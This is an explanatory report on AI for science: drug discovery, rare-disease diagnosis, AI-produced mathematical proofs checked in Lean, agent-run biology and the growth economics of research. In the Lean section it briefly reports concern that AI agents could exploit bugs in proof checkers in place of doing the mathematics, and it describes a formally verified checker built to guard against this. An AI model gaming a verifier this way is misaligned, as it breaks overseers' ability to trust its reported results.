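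If the lack of response is real, Hill and Stein think the more likely explanation is that knowing a protein's structure is not enough by itself to develop a drug. With HIV, researchers knew that the protease mattered before they had its structure. For most of the proteins whose structures AlphaFold has revealed, nobody yet knows how blocking them would affect a disease. Researchers may be starting to find out, because papers on the role of these proteins in disease had increased sharply by 2024. Hill and Stein doubt the alternative explanation, that biologists had already solved the structures of all the proteins worth targeting. A US government programme estimates that drugs could act on as many as 4,500 human proteins, and approved drugs target only about 15% of them.

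A predicted shape may also not be good enough for a chemist. Henderson writes in Drug Discovery News that this depends heavily on the target and the question.

### Diagnosing rare diseases

Genome models could help some patients sooner than drug design can, because doctors can act on a diagnosis without waiting ten years for a new medicine. Even when no treatment exists, a diagnosis may spare a child further tests and help the parents understand the risk to their next child.

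So far the results are mostly leads, such as the candidate genes identified using popEVE. A candidate gene leads to a diagnosis only with further evidence, such as other patients with similar symptoms and damage to the same gene. There does not seem to be a reliable count of patients diagnosed because of these models. Such a count would be hard to produce because doctors use a model's score as one piece of evidence among several and might have reached the same diagnosis without it.

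A hospital could measure the benefit by giving doctors the scores for a random half of its undiagnosed patients and comparing how many confirmed diagnoses each half received, and how quickly. Until somebody reports such a trial, the evidence for using these models in the clinic is their accuracy with variants that experts have already classified. The AlphaGenome Atlas is probably too new to have changed this.

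### AI-designed drugs in human trials

By October 2026 the FDA had not given full approval to any drug that AI had discovered or designed, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. The closest is zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug with an FDA decision due in early 2027. Even if it is approved, people will argue about how much credit AI deserves, because Nimbus, the company that discovered it, combined machine learning with physics-based simulations. There is also no agreed definition of an AI-discovered drug, and the label can cover anything from choosing the target to designing the whole molecule.

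Other results are mixed. One early AI candidate was dropped during its first human trial, and another failed in its second stage of testing. But Club degli Investitori's *From algorithm to clinic* reports that in December 2025 the American company Recursion announced a lasting reduction in polyps among patients with a rare hereditary cancer condition. This was an early trial, and fewer polyps do not necessarily mean fewer cancers.

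A drug from Isomorphic Labs, which Hassabis founded in 2021, would test his argument better than any of these. AlphaFold 3, which the company developed with Google DeepMind, predicts how proteins interact with drug molecules and DNA. Isomorphic's newer system, IsoDDE, also estimates how tightly a molecule will bind, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026). A chemist can use that estimate to choose which of the many molecules that seem to fit are worth making.

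Isomorphic's first human trials are behind schedule. The company planned to design medicines faster, more cheaply and with a higher chance of success, Fortune (2025) reported. In 2024 Hassabis expected its drugs to enter human trials by the end of 2025. No trial had begun by then, and the target moved to the end of 2026, according to Agent Scout (2026). In April 2026 the company's president, Max Jaderberg, said it was still "gearing up to go into the clinic". When Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced a new round of funding on 17 November, it described good results in preclinical tests, which come before any tests in people, and spoke of moving its first programmes "towards clinical trials", but it had not announced the start of any trial.

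Investors seem untroubled by the delay. The November round raised $5 billion, bringing the company's total to $7.7 billion. Jensen (2026) notes in *AI drugmaker Isomorphic restocks with $5B fundraise* that Isomorphic had received the two largest investments in biotechnology that year. Investment on this scale shows that well-informed people expect success, but they are relying on the same forecasts. It also counts against the idea that the chatbot race has deprived scientific AI of funds, at least where investors can see a profit.

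The profit motive can also limit researchers' access to these models. AlphaFold 2 spread quickly because DeepMind published its code and gave away the predictions. Scientific American reports that Isomorphic has not released IsoDDE, and that its technical report gives other researchers little idea of how to achieve similar results. If the system is as good as the company says, most laboratories will benefit only through whatever medicines it eventually produces.

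### Why better molecules still fail

A drug has to pass three phases of human trials. Phase 1 tests its safety and dose, usually in 20 to 100 people. Phase 2 tests whether it seems to work, in up to several hundred patients. Phase 3 tests it on 300 to 3,000 patients, often against an existing treatment. According to FDA figures in the tracker, about 70% of drugs pass phase 1, 33% pass phase 2 and 25–30% pass phase 3, so of every 100 drugs that enter trials, about 23 pass phase 2 and about six pass phase 3.

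Drugs fail mainly because they do not help patients or because they harm them. A molecule may fit its target perfectly and still do nothing for the disease if the target is not an important cause or the body has another way of doing what the target does. The molecule may also attach to other proteins, or the liver may turn it into something poisonous. Researchers can predict very little of this from the shape of the target protein.

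AI may already be helping with safety. Dubach cites a 2024 analysis by Jayatunga and colleagues, in which at least 80% of AI-discovered molecules succeeded in early trials. He calls the next stage the "Phase II wall", because a drug must prove effective there. The table below shows how much difference an improvement at each stage would make. The first row uses the FDA's figures, with the midpoint for phase 3, and the other two are hypothetical.

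| | Pass phase 1 | Pass phase 2 | Pass phase 3 | Pass all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical drugs | 70% | 33% | 27.5% | 6% |
| Safer molecules | 90% | 33% | 27.5% | 8% |
| Better-chosen targets | 70% | 66% | 27.5% | 13% |

Making molecules much safer, so that more pass phase 1, adds only two successes for every 100 drugs. Doubling the pass rate in phase 2 doubles the number of successes, but that requires knowing which proteins drive a disease. Genome models may eventually help more with this than AlphaFold does, because they can link a variant in a patient's DNA to a particular gene and type of cell. But they are newer, and drugs based on their predictions would have to go through development from the start.

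Protein models cannot shorten clinical trials. Phase 1 lasts several months, phase 2 up to two years and phase 3 between one and four. If Isomorphic gives its first drug to volunteers in early 2027 and everything goes well, the company could apply for approval in about 2029 at the earliest, and perhaps not until 2033.

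## What have general-purpose models delivered, in science and outside it?

Supporters of general-purpose models expect them to produce new medicines and other discoveries sooner than a collection of narrow tools would. Some very strong evidence for this view emerged in 2026, nearly all of it from mathematics and theoretical computer science.

### From small improvements to famous problems

As recently as 2025, AI made only modest contributions to research mathematics. One of the better systems was Google's AlphaEvolve, in which a language model writes programs to find a solution, an automatic scorer ranks the results, and the model revises the best programs. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that Javier Gómez-Serrano and his colleagues tried it on 67 problems. AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known solution in 23 cases, matched it in 36 and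 fell short in the other eight. Gómez-Serrano thought an expert might have obtained any one of the results in a few months.

Progress in the second half of 2026 was much faster. djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved within six months. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when no year had more than four. AI solved some of these problems alone, and people who relied heavily on AI solved others.

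Among the top 300 problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. This is evidence against the suspicion that AI mainly finds counterexamples, which can be easier than proving that something always holds. The ranking favours famous problems, which aren't always important.

At least one of these results came from a model that anybody could use. According to Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*, OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol to prove the cycle double cover conjecture, which had been open for half a century, and timed the announcement to the model's full public release. The prompt encouraged the model not to give up. The conjecture is about networks of points joined by lines. It states that in any network without a "bridge", a line whose removal would cut part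 of the network off, you can choose a set of closed loops so that every line belongs to exactly two of them. On a cube, for instance, the outlines of the six faces work because each edge borders two faces.

In September, OpenAI announced a much bigger result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Quanta Magazine explains that mathematicians wanted to know whether the equations can break down and produce a "singularity", even when the forces acting on the fluid are smooth. An internal OpenAI model proved that they can. This was only the second solution to any of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a $1 million prize. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that rumours about the proof's origins had already spread among mathematicians, and that OpenAI denied all the allegations.

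### Hundreds of results at once

On 6 October, OpenAI released hundreds of papers on open problems from most areas of mathematics. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examines the release. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 open problems and reported results on 372. OpenAI described 63% of these as full solutions and another 27% as solutions of special cases. That makes about 234 full solutions, or 6% of the problems the model tried.

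Such a low success rate matters little if attempts are cheap. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that the computing for each result cost $100 to $1,000. If failures cost as much as successes, all 4,000 attempts would have cost between $400,000 and $4 million. That is about $1,700 to $17,000 for each full solution, which is usually less than a few months of a mathematician's salary.

By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for new mathematics. A more lasting problem is that OpenAI published its prompts for only ten results, so outsiders cannot see how much help the model received with the rest.

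Later that month, OpenAI's AI refuted the *Exponential Time Hypothesis*, on which much of theoretical computer science relied. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle made up of a list of conditions on *n* yes-or-no variables. Each condition involves three of the variables, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", and the task is to find out whether any set of answers satisfies every condition. Trying every set means checking up to 2ⁿ of them, so each extra variable doubles the work. Researchers had found faster methods, but their running time still grew exponentially, and the hypothesis was that this would be true of any method.

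The new method's running time is 2 to a power that grows more slowly than *n*, the number of variables. If that power were the square root of *n*, which is only an illustration, the number of steps for 10,000 variables would fall from 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ to 2¹⁰⁰. That is still far too many for any computer, so the result won't necessarily make software faster.

The refutation of the exponential time hypothesis has mainly affected theory so far. Computer scientist Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that many proofs that other problems are hard had assumed the hypothesis and have now lost that support. The refutation came with a machine-checked proof, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic then published its own proof, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), and said that an internal Claude model had found the central method on 16 October without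 human input.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The most famous result of the year concerns prime numbers. Mathematicians have a standard formula for estimating how many primes there are up to a large number *x*, and the Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, limits how wrong the estimate can be. For all but small values of *x*,

error ≤ √x × ln(x) / 8π

When *x* is a trillion, the limit is about 1.1 million, which is tiny compared with the 37.6 billion primes in that range. Riemann stated the hypothesis in terms of a function called zeta. He thought that all the points where zeta equals zero lie on a single line, apart from some that are well understood.

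In August, an Anthropic employee asked an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, the conjecture that all nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie on a single line. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that Claude failed, but that it increased the share of zeros proved to lie on the line from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%.

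Three months later, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a complete proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. It also covers part of a broader statement, the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, notes that the proof came without a readable paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Alpöge published about 17 million lines of computer code instead.

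Alpöge spent months guiding the work, whereas OpenAI had got most of its October results from a single prompt. The proof is therefore better evidence of what an expert can do with a general-purpose model than of what the model can do alone.

Even so, these results are the strongest argument against concentrating on narrow scientific tools. Claude and ChatGPT can write letters, repair programs and prove theorems, and nobody had to build a separate model for number theory, graph theory or fluid dynamics. But the Riemann and Navier–Stokes proofs came from internal models that the public could not use. In Hassabis's imagined history, laboratories would have kept general AI to themselves for longer, and they could still have used it to produce such proofs. However, they might not have had such models by 2026 without the money and competition that chatbots brought.

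### Why a proof can be checked in a day

Computers could check 17 million lines of code that nobody could read in a day. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. There are too many steps to check by hand, so mathematicians use software such as Lean. They write the theorem and its proof in Lean's language, and a small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if every step follows from earlier ones.

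A successful check proves whatever the code states, which may not be what its author meant. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when *a*, *b* and *c* are positive whole numbers and *n* is 3 or more. An obvious way to write this in Lean uses the "natural numbers", which in Lean include zero. That makes the statement false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would still accept the statement as properly written, but it would not accept any proof of it.

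Buzzard set out four questions to ask about such code, particularly if AI wrote it. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) went through them within a day of Alpöge's release:

1. **Is the statement correct?** The hypothesis was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and experts had vetted it there.

2. **Does the code compile?** Dozens of people compiled it without errors.

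3. **Does it prove the right statement?** Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly the one in Mathlib.

4. **Is the proof valid?** Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted it.

The fourth question became more pressing in 2026. Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that AI models had become very good at finding bugs in Lean's kernel and similar programs, and some people worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of doing the mathematics. Breitner hasn't seen an agent do this unless somebody asked it to, but wrote a checker with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false result. The communities used it on the Riemann proof.

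Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, repeated the work independently, which anyone with a large enough computer can do. He reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 files compiled and that a second kernel found no errors in the nearly 1.5 million definitions and intermediate results the theorems depend on.

On the same day as Alpöge's release, a colleague posted Alessandro Masullo's human-written, 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis. Torres reports that readers using AI models found problems in it within hours. But without formal code, somebody has to read and understand a proof before accepting it, which can take years for one of that length.

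The October results have been checked less thoroughly. Buzzard counts 722 papers in OpenAI's release, about 45% of them with some Lean code. For about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves only a lesser result from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. Nobody had yet done the remaining checks for many of the papers, though Buzzard has no reason to expect those checks to fail.

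A checked proof may also teach mathematicians very little at first. Rubinstein has started a guide to the Riemann proof with help from Claude and two rival AI systems. The second draft is 265 pages long and reduces the argument to 13 hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. It does not yet explain why the Riemann hypothesis is true.

### What the new mathematics is good for

Proving a theorem is a scientific achievement, but not yet a practical benefit such as a better harvest or an earlier diagnosis. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knew of no direct practical use for any of OpenAI's early October results. One of them was a faster algorithm for the Fourier transform, a calculation that phones and medical scanners use constantly. The standard method takes time proportional to *n* × log *n*, where *n* is the number of data points. The new one raises the logarithm to the power 0.9999999999999.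 For a billion data points, the formula gives a time saving of less than one part in a trillion.

But Aaronson, a computer scientist, has no doubt that some of the ideas would prove useful once people understood them. That is reasonable, since mathematicians often develop ideas long before anybody finds a use for them. So a mathematical result may take as long to bring a practical benefit as a protein structure takes to lead to a drug.

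### What 950 agents found in 21 hours

Biology has been a harder test. On 23 September, Anthropic announced that it had set up a molecular biology laboratory earlier in the year. Claude agents read the literature on difficult problems and propose hypotheses, which human scientists test by experiment. Anthropic said the laboratory had made its first discovery.

MIT Technology Review's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* describes a search in which 950 agents worked for 21 hours. That is almost 20,000 hours of work, or about ten working years for one person. The agents found a pattern of repeated DNA around a known enzyme, but not a new enzyme. Anthropic said that nobody had described the pattern before and that it was reminiscent of the repeats that led to CRISPR, the gene-editing technology.

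The comparison annoyed some biologists. One wrote in a widely shared post that finding odd clusters of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and the head of the drug company Eli Lilly agreed. The history of CRISPR supports this view. Researchers noticed its repeats in 1987, but others didn't show until 2012 that the system could cut DNA at a chosen place. Critics also pointed to earlier research and accused Anthropic of exaggeration.

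MIT Technology Review accepts that narrowing the possibilities is useful in itself, but argues that companies need a clear standard for what counts as a discovery. It also questions whether an AI system should get credit as a discoverer. In practice, new knowledge comes from many people collaborating with a growing set of tools.

Mathematics avoids most of this argument. A solution to a problem that has been listed as unsolved for fifty years is clearly new, and Lean can establish that it is correct. The statement of the theorem is also the whole claim. "This pattern resembles the one behind CRISPR" is much vaguer, since it might refer to the arrangement of the letters, what they do, or how useful they will be.

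To find out what the repeats do, researchers would have to grow the bacteria, see whether they make RNA from the repeats, remove the repeats and look for a change, and then work out how the enzyme is involved. Running more agents would not make the cells grow faster. An experiment can also fail for an unrelated reason, such as a contaminated sample. Even if it succeeds, the result might not hold in another species, so a second laboratory has to repeat the experiment.

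So AI's success in mathematics is due in large part to fast computer checks. AlphaEvolve works only on problems where a program can score each attempt. Lean does this for proofs, and a coding agent can run its own program to see whether it works, but most of biology has no similar check.

### How scientists use the two kinds of model

Most scientists who use AI aren't trying to automate discovery. The broadest evidence on what they do with it comes from Google's September 2026 study, in which Codreanu and colleagues combined three sources of data:

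- **Conversations.** They took about 15 million anonymised interactions with Gemini, from its app, Google's AI search mode and the service that lets programmers connect to the model. To isolate scientific work, they used software to remove personal and educational conversations, kept only the occupations in which research is concentrated, and then removed the non-scientists within those occupations.

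- **Specialised models.** They compiled an inventory of more than 2,600, from protein prediction to weather forecasting, and recorded how often other researchers cited them.

- **A survey.** They asked more than 600 scientists how they used AI and what effect it had.

They then sorted all three by the same list of scientific tasks, which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had developed. This let them see whether language models and specialised models do the same work.

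Scientists use language models and specialised models for largely different tasks. They use language models for general analysis, coding and preparing papers, and specialised models to make predictions in their own field and to generate, classify or simulate data. Scientists in the survey used specialised models about as much as they used coding assistants, so a study of chatbots alone would miss a large part of what AI does for science.

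Codreanu and colleagues conclude that language models and specialised models are *complements*, which in economics means that having more of one makes the other more valuable, as with printers and ink. Their evidence that the two do different tasks is consistent with this but doesn't establish it, because tools can do different tasks without making each other more valuable. A stronger test would be whether scientists start to use specialised models more when they get better language models.

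Nearly half of the surveyed scientists said they used AI every day. On average, they estimated that it saved them almost seven hours a week, and they put most of this time back into research. They also reported more insights from other fields.

These are the scientists' own estimates, and it is difficult to judge how long a job would have taken without help. The study had no comparison group that worked without AI, and scientists who like AI may have been more willing to answer the survey. The seven-hour figure is therefore evidence that scientists find AI useful, but only a rough measure of how much faster science is progressing.

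Scientists in the survey also reported spending a lot of time checking what AI had produced, and a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, because AI speeds up analysis and computing more than physical experiments. For example, if a laboratory can test ten ideas a month and AI helps its members produce 15, the backlog grows by five a month.

Survey respondents also noticed a shift towards safer questions. That contrasts with the effect of AlphaFold, after which biologists as a whole moved towards neglected proteins. The survey covers many kinds of AI and relies on impressions, so the two findings don't contradict each other. But they suggest that a tool that fills a particular gap in knowledge may broaden research more than one that helps scientists with their existing work.

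Google has an obvious commercial interest in these results, since it builds both kinds of model and benefits from a finding that scientists need both. Of the 18 authors, 15 work at or are affiliated with Google or Google DeepMind, including James Manyika, who discussed AI for science with Hassabis earlier in the year. But few outsiders could have examined 15 million Gemini conversations, and the paper discloses the backlog and the checking.

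### An agent with a specialised tool

The division of labour is easiest to see when an agent uses a specialised model directly. Suppose a doctor asks an agent to investigate a child with unexplained muscle weakness and a long list of unusual variants. The agent might work as follows:

1. It searches the medical literature for genes that researchers have connected with similar symptoms.

2. It looks up the child's variants in the AlphaGenome Atlas and picks out those with high scores in or near these genes.

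3. For the most promising variant, it writes a short program to run AlphaGenome, which predicts that the variant halves the gene's activity in muscle.

4. The agent explains this to the doctor in words and suggests a laboratory test of a muscle sample.

AlphaGenome predicts the gene's activity, while the language model chooses the query, puts it into the form AlphaGenome requires and interprets the result. Neither model could do the whole job, because AlphaGenome cannot read a medical history and the language model was not trained on the thousands of tracks of laboratory measurements that AlphaGenome learned from.

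Combining an agent with a specialised model introduces mistakes that the specialised model would not make on its own. The agent might request a prediction for the wrong tissue, or count two overlapping scores as separate evidence. A fluent explanation could make such an error hard to notice. An agent that can run programs also brings risks that a simple predictor does not.

If scientists come to work this way, better agents will increase the use of specialised models, making the two economic complements. This way of working would also weaken the argument that general-purpose models make specialised ones unnecessary, because an agent with no good model to call would have to guess or run an experiment.

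### When general models beat scientific ones

Some specialised models do compete with chatbots. Developers have trained *scientific language models* on research papers to answer questions about chemistry, biology or physics. *SciTrust 2.0* (2025) tested the trustworthiness of language models in science and found that general-purpose models did better overall than those built for science.

The general-purpose models may have won because they were larger and newer, rather than because specialising in science is a mistake. But the result makes sense, because their training data already includes scientific papers and textbooks, along with other text from which they can learn the reading and reasoning skills needed to answer scientific questions. A research group with a modest budget will also struggle to keep up with companies that spend far more on training.

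The same reasoning does not apply to WeatherNext or AlphaFold. WeatherNext learns from weather archives and produces maps, while AlphaFold learns from measured protein structures and produces coordinates; neither produces sentences. A chatbot asked about tomorrow's wind will do best to look up a forecast. Evo 2 resembles a language model but belongs in this group too, because training on more English would not obviously help it predict the next letter of a genome.

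The evidence that general-purpose models have overtaken specialised ones therefore applies mainly to tasks that people can do in words, code or mathematical symbols. These tasks make up a great deal of scientific work, including most of mathematics, but they exclude work such as forecasting the weather from a million atmospheric measurements.

### What people gain outside science

Most chatbot users are not scientists, and a fair comparison has to count what they gain. People use chatbots to draft letters, translate documents, get help with homework or ask about a medical symptom. The Gemini app has at least 950 million users a month, far more than any specialised scientific model has directly, though many people benefit from a weather forecast without knowing which model produced it.

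The value of these uses is hard to measure because many of them are free. Economists use the term *consumer surplus* for what a product is worth to a person minus what they pay for it. If someone would pay up to $15 a month for a chatbot but uses a free one, the surplus is $15 a month, and none of it appears in the company's sales. One way to estimate it is to offer people money to go without the product for a month and see how much they ask for.

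Small benefits add up when so many people receive them. If the average Gemini user valued the app at $5 a month, the total would be about $57 billion a year (950 million × $5 × 12). The $5 is invented, and a proper estimate would subtract any harm from wrong answers or wasted time. But the example shows why chatbots' benefits still count when compared with those of a cancer drug. Anyone choosing between the two paths has to weigh modest gains for many people now against much larger gains for patients later.

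At work, the clearest effects are in programming. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30% (described by MIT Sloan in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, 2026). With AI, a team that used to make 100 code changes and ten releases in a given period would make up to 280 changes but only 13 releases, or up to about 22 changes per release instead of ten.

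| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to the code | 100 | up to 280 |
| Releases | 10 | 13 |
| Changes per release | 10 | up to about 22 |

Some of the extra changes may make each release better. Others may be small, or may be waiting for somebody to review and test them, like the scientists' untested hypotheses. A 30% rise in releases would still be a large gain in most industries, but downloads did not rise to match. Users may have been less interested in the extra software or had no time to try it.

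Figures on releases and downloads also leave out software that people write only for themselves. A biologist who uses a chatbot to write a program that sorts microscope images will probably never release it. Such programs could be among the most useful contributions of general-purpose models to science, but for now the best evidence about them is what scientists report in surveys.

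## Do the benefits of scientific AI compound?

Supporters of putting science first also claim that the benefits of specialised models compound, with each discovery speeding up later ones. Growth economists have worked out what must be true for that to happen.

### Three kinds of gain

Suppose we could measure the useful knowledge in a field with an index that starts at 100 and grows by 1% a year. A new tool might add 10% to the index at once without changing the growth rate. It might raise the growth rate to 2% for ten years. Or it might raise the growth rate to 2% permanently.

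| | After 30 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| No new tool | 135 | 270 |
| One-time gain of 10% | 148 | 298 |
| Faster growth for ten years | 149 | 298 |
| Faster growth for good | 181 | 724 |

Like the one-time gain, the ten-year rise in growth leaves a field with more knowledge than it would otherwise have, but it does not permanently speed up learning.

A benefit can also recur without compounding. A better hurricane model may save lives every year that forecasters use it, but one year's gain won't make the next year's any larger.

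### The growth equation

Economists often describe the growth of knowledge with this equation:

dA/dt = θ S^λ A^φ

- *A* is the stock of knowledge, which economists usually measure through productivity, and dA/dt is the rate at which it grows.
- *S* is research effort, such as the number of researchers.
- θ (theta) covers whatever else makes research productive, including better instruments.
- λ (lambda) allows for duplication. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as many discoveries. If it is 0.5, they make only about 41% more, because some of them do the same work.
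- φ (phi) is the effect of existing knowledge on new discoveries. It is positive if past discoveries help researchers to make new ones, and negative if the easy discoveries have gone.

Dividing both sides by *A* gives the percentage growth rate:

growth rate = θ S^λ / A^(1 − φ)

If φ is exactly 1, *A* drops out of the right-hand side. A fixed number of researchers could keep knowledge growing at the same percentage rate for ever, and hiring more would raise that rate permanently. If φ is below 1, the growing stock of knowledge lowers the growth rate, so any extra research effort raises growth only for a time.

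Charles Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, puts φ at about −2 for the US economy, assuming that λ is 1. Suppose knowledge is growing by 1% a year and an AI tool doubles θ. Growth jumps to 2%, but because 1 − φ is 3, it returns to 1% once knowledge is 26% above the path it would otherwise have followed (1.26³ ≈ 2). By Jones's formula, half of the extra growth is gone after 14 years. Research effort also has to rise by 3% a year throughout to keep the underlying growth at 1%.

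A temporary effect can last a long time. Jones puts φ at about 0.8 for computer chips, which gives a half-life of about 200 years by the same calculation. He also estimates that more than 80% of the growth in US incomes since 1950 came from changes that cannot raise growth for ever, such as longer schooling and a larger share of people working in research. A tool like AlphaFold could therefore be extremely valuable without changing the long-run growth rate.

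### Ideas are getting harder to find

The main evidence that φ is below 1 comes from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They divided each field's growth rate by its number of researchers and called the result research productivity. This would stay constant if φ were 1, but they found it falling almost everywhere they looked.

Their best-known example is Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Research productivity also fell by about 5% a year for crop yields and at a similar rate for reducing deaths from cancer and heart disease.

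Bloom and colleagues also looked at the entire US economy, because new fields could make up for falling research productivity in old ones. Since the 1930s, research effort had risen 23-fold while economic productivity growth had slowed, which means that research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41. This measure is rough because economic productivity depends on much besides research, but the fall is so large that better data would probably still show one.

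A decline of 5% a year halves research productivity in about 14 years. An AI tool that made medical researchers twice as productive would therefore return their productivity to its level about 14 years earlier, and the decline would then resume. To offset the decline, somebody would have to keep producing tools as good as the first.

### Inventing a method of invention

Some inventions make it easier to invent other things. The classic example is hybrid corn, which the economist Zvi Griliches described in 1957. Breeders had found a way of crossing lines of corn that produced much better plants, and they could reuse it to develop varieties for different places. Griliches called this "the invention of a method of inventing".

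*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation* (Cockburn, Henderson and Stern, 2018) adds that such methods differ in how widely they apply. Mice genetically engineered to develop cancer transformed biomedical research but are no use in designing aircraft. Lenses were used in spectacles and then in microscopes and telescopes, which opened up new sciences. Cockburn, Henderson and Stern expect deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, to be more like lenses.

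AlphaFold itself is more like the mice, because it gives biologists a new way to form hypotheses, but only about proteins and the molecules that interact with them. The method of training neural networks, by contrast, applies to every field, and chatbots rely on it too. Crediting specialised models with the full breadth of that method would therefore be a mistake.

Hybrid corn is also a warning, because a very successful method of invention gave farmers a long series of better varieties, yet each improvement still took more research than the last. According to Jones, corn and soybeans are among the crops and technologies where new ideas have become harder to find most quickly, with φ at around −5 or −6.

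### What builds on what in weather and genomics

Public databases are the strongest case for compounding. Many people can use the same database without depleting it, and some will use it in ways its creators never planned. Crystallographers filled the Protein Data Bank for their own purposes, and DeepMind later used it to train AlphaFold. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, gives some of the credit for AlphaFold to the statistical methods and data repositories that biologists had built up since the 1990s. Similarly, most AI weather models were trained on ERA5, an archive of past weather.

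Even so, a database gives most of its boost once. Biologists can follow up many leads from AlphaFold's 200 million predicted structures, but the best leads will run out unless somebody adds new information. In the growth equation, releasing the database raises θ once. Cockburn and colleagues also expected companies to race to acquire large datasets and keep them private, which would stop other researchers from building on them.

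The benefits of predictions that take little compute compound more in genomics than in weather forecasting, because people stop needing a forecast once the storm has passed. A correct prediction that a variant reduces a gene's activity in the liver will still be correct in ten years, and other researchers can build on it.

New data could create a feedback loop if a model's predictions led to measurements that improved the next model. This hardly happens in weather forecasting, where the archive gains one year of data each year however good the forecasts are. It is more plausible in genomics, because a laboratory can choose experiments on cases where the model is uncertain. But the 107 million human cells that helped train AlphaGenome 2 do not seem to have come from following up the first model's predictions. AlphaFold made it easier for laboratories to solve new structures, but studies disagree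 about whether those structures are of unfamiliar kinds, which would be the most useful for training a future model.

Researchers have also used specialised models to build others. Google DeepMind adapted AlphaFold to make AlphaMissense, whose predictions now form part of the variant scores in the AlphaGenome Atlas. But many of the ideas behind specialised models came from elsewhere in AI. GenCast uses a method from image generators, and Evo 2 works much like the models behind chatbots. Some of the apparent compounding within scientific AI is therefore progress in general AI that scientists have applied.

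### How far ahead anyone can predict the weather

Meteorologists usually put the natural limit of day-to-day weather forecasting at about two weeks. The atmosphere is chaotic, so tiny errors in the starting conditions grow until the forecast is no better than a guess based on the time of year. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that better measurements could not extend this limit indefinitely.

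Forecasts can run into a limit even if measurements keep improving. In an invented example, halving the errors in today's measurements makes forecasts useful for two more days. The remaining errors are in smaller features, such as individual clouds, and these grow faster. Halving the errors again might therefore add only one more day, and a third halving only half a day. The total gain (2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …) would never reach four days, no matter how good the measurements became.

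The two-week limit applies to the weather on a particular day. The chance of a wet or dry month depends partly on slower influences such as ocean temperature, which is one reason monsoon forecasts can be useful several weeks ahead. Forecasts within the two weeks can also still improve a lot, especially for rain and storm intensity. But progress in forecasting cannot compound indefinitely, because only so much of the weather can be predicted, whereas genomics has no known limit as close as this one.

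### When one step gets faster

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, of which 30 go on analysis that AI could do instantly. The other 70 days remain, so the project runs

100 / 70 ≈ 1.43 times as fast.

This is a case of Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to work out how much a faster component will speed up a whole system. The slow steps soon dominate:

| Share of the time that AI makes instantaneous | Speed of the whole project |
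|---|---|
| 30% | 1.43 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 80% | 5 times |
| 90% | 10 times |

Running a project 1.43 times as fast is still a good result. If every project in a field sped up by that much, the effect would equal a 43% rise in θ. With φ at −2, the field's stock of knowledge would eventually be about 13% larger than without the speedup.

The calculation assumes the other 70 days are fixed, but they may not be. *AI's most important number has never been measured* points out that published estimates of how much work must stay human come from studies of how people spend their time now, which may be more time than the work requires. If those 70 days are spent testing ten molecules, and a better model allows the laboratory to test only the best five, the project shrinks to 35 days and runs almost three times as fast. Cao Yuan, a former Google DeepMind scientist, makes a similar point in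 Huxiu's *深度对话：AI for Science 爆发了，但真正的天花板还没到* (2026). He considers checking ideas by experiment the biggest bottleneck in scientific AI and sees two ways around it: robots that do experiments faster, and models good enough that scientists need fewer experiments.

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) turns this reasoning into a formal model. AI's effect on a field depends on the share of research tasks it can do, how well it does them, and how much the remaining tasks slow progress. In his model, a small improvement in machines speeds up progress in proportion to their share of research spending. If machines account for 20% of the budget, making them 10% better speeds up progress by about 2%.

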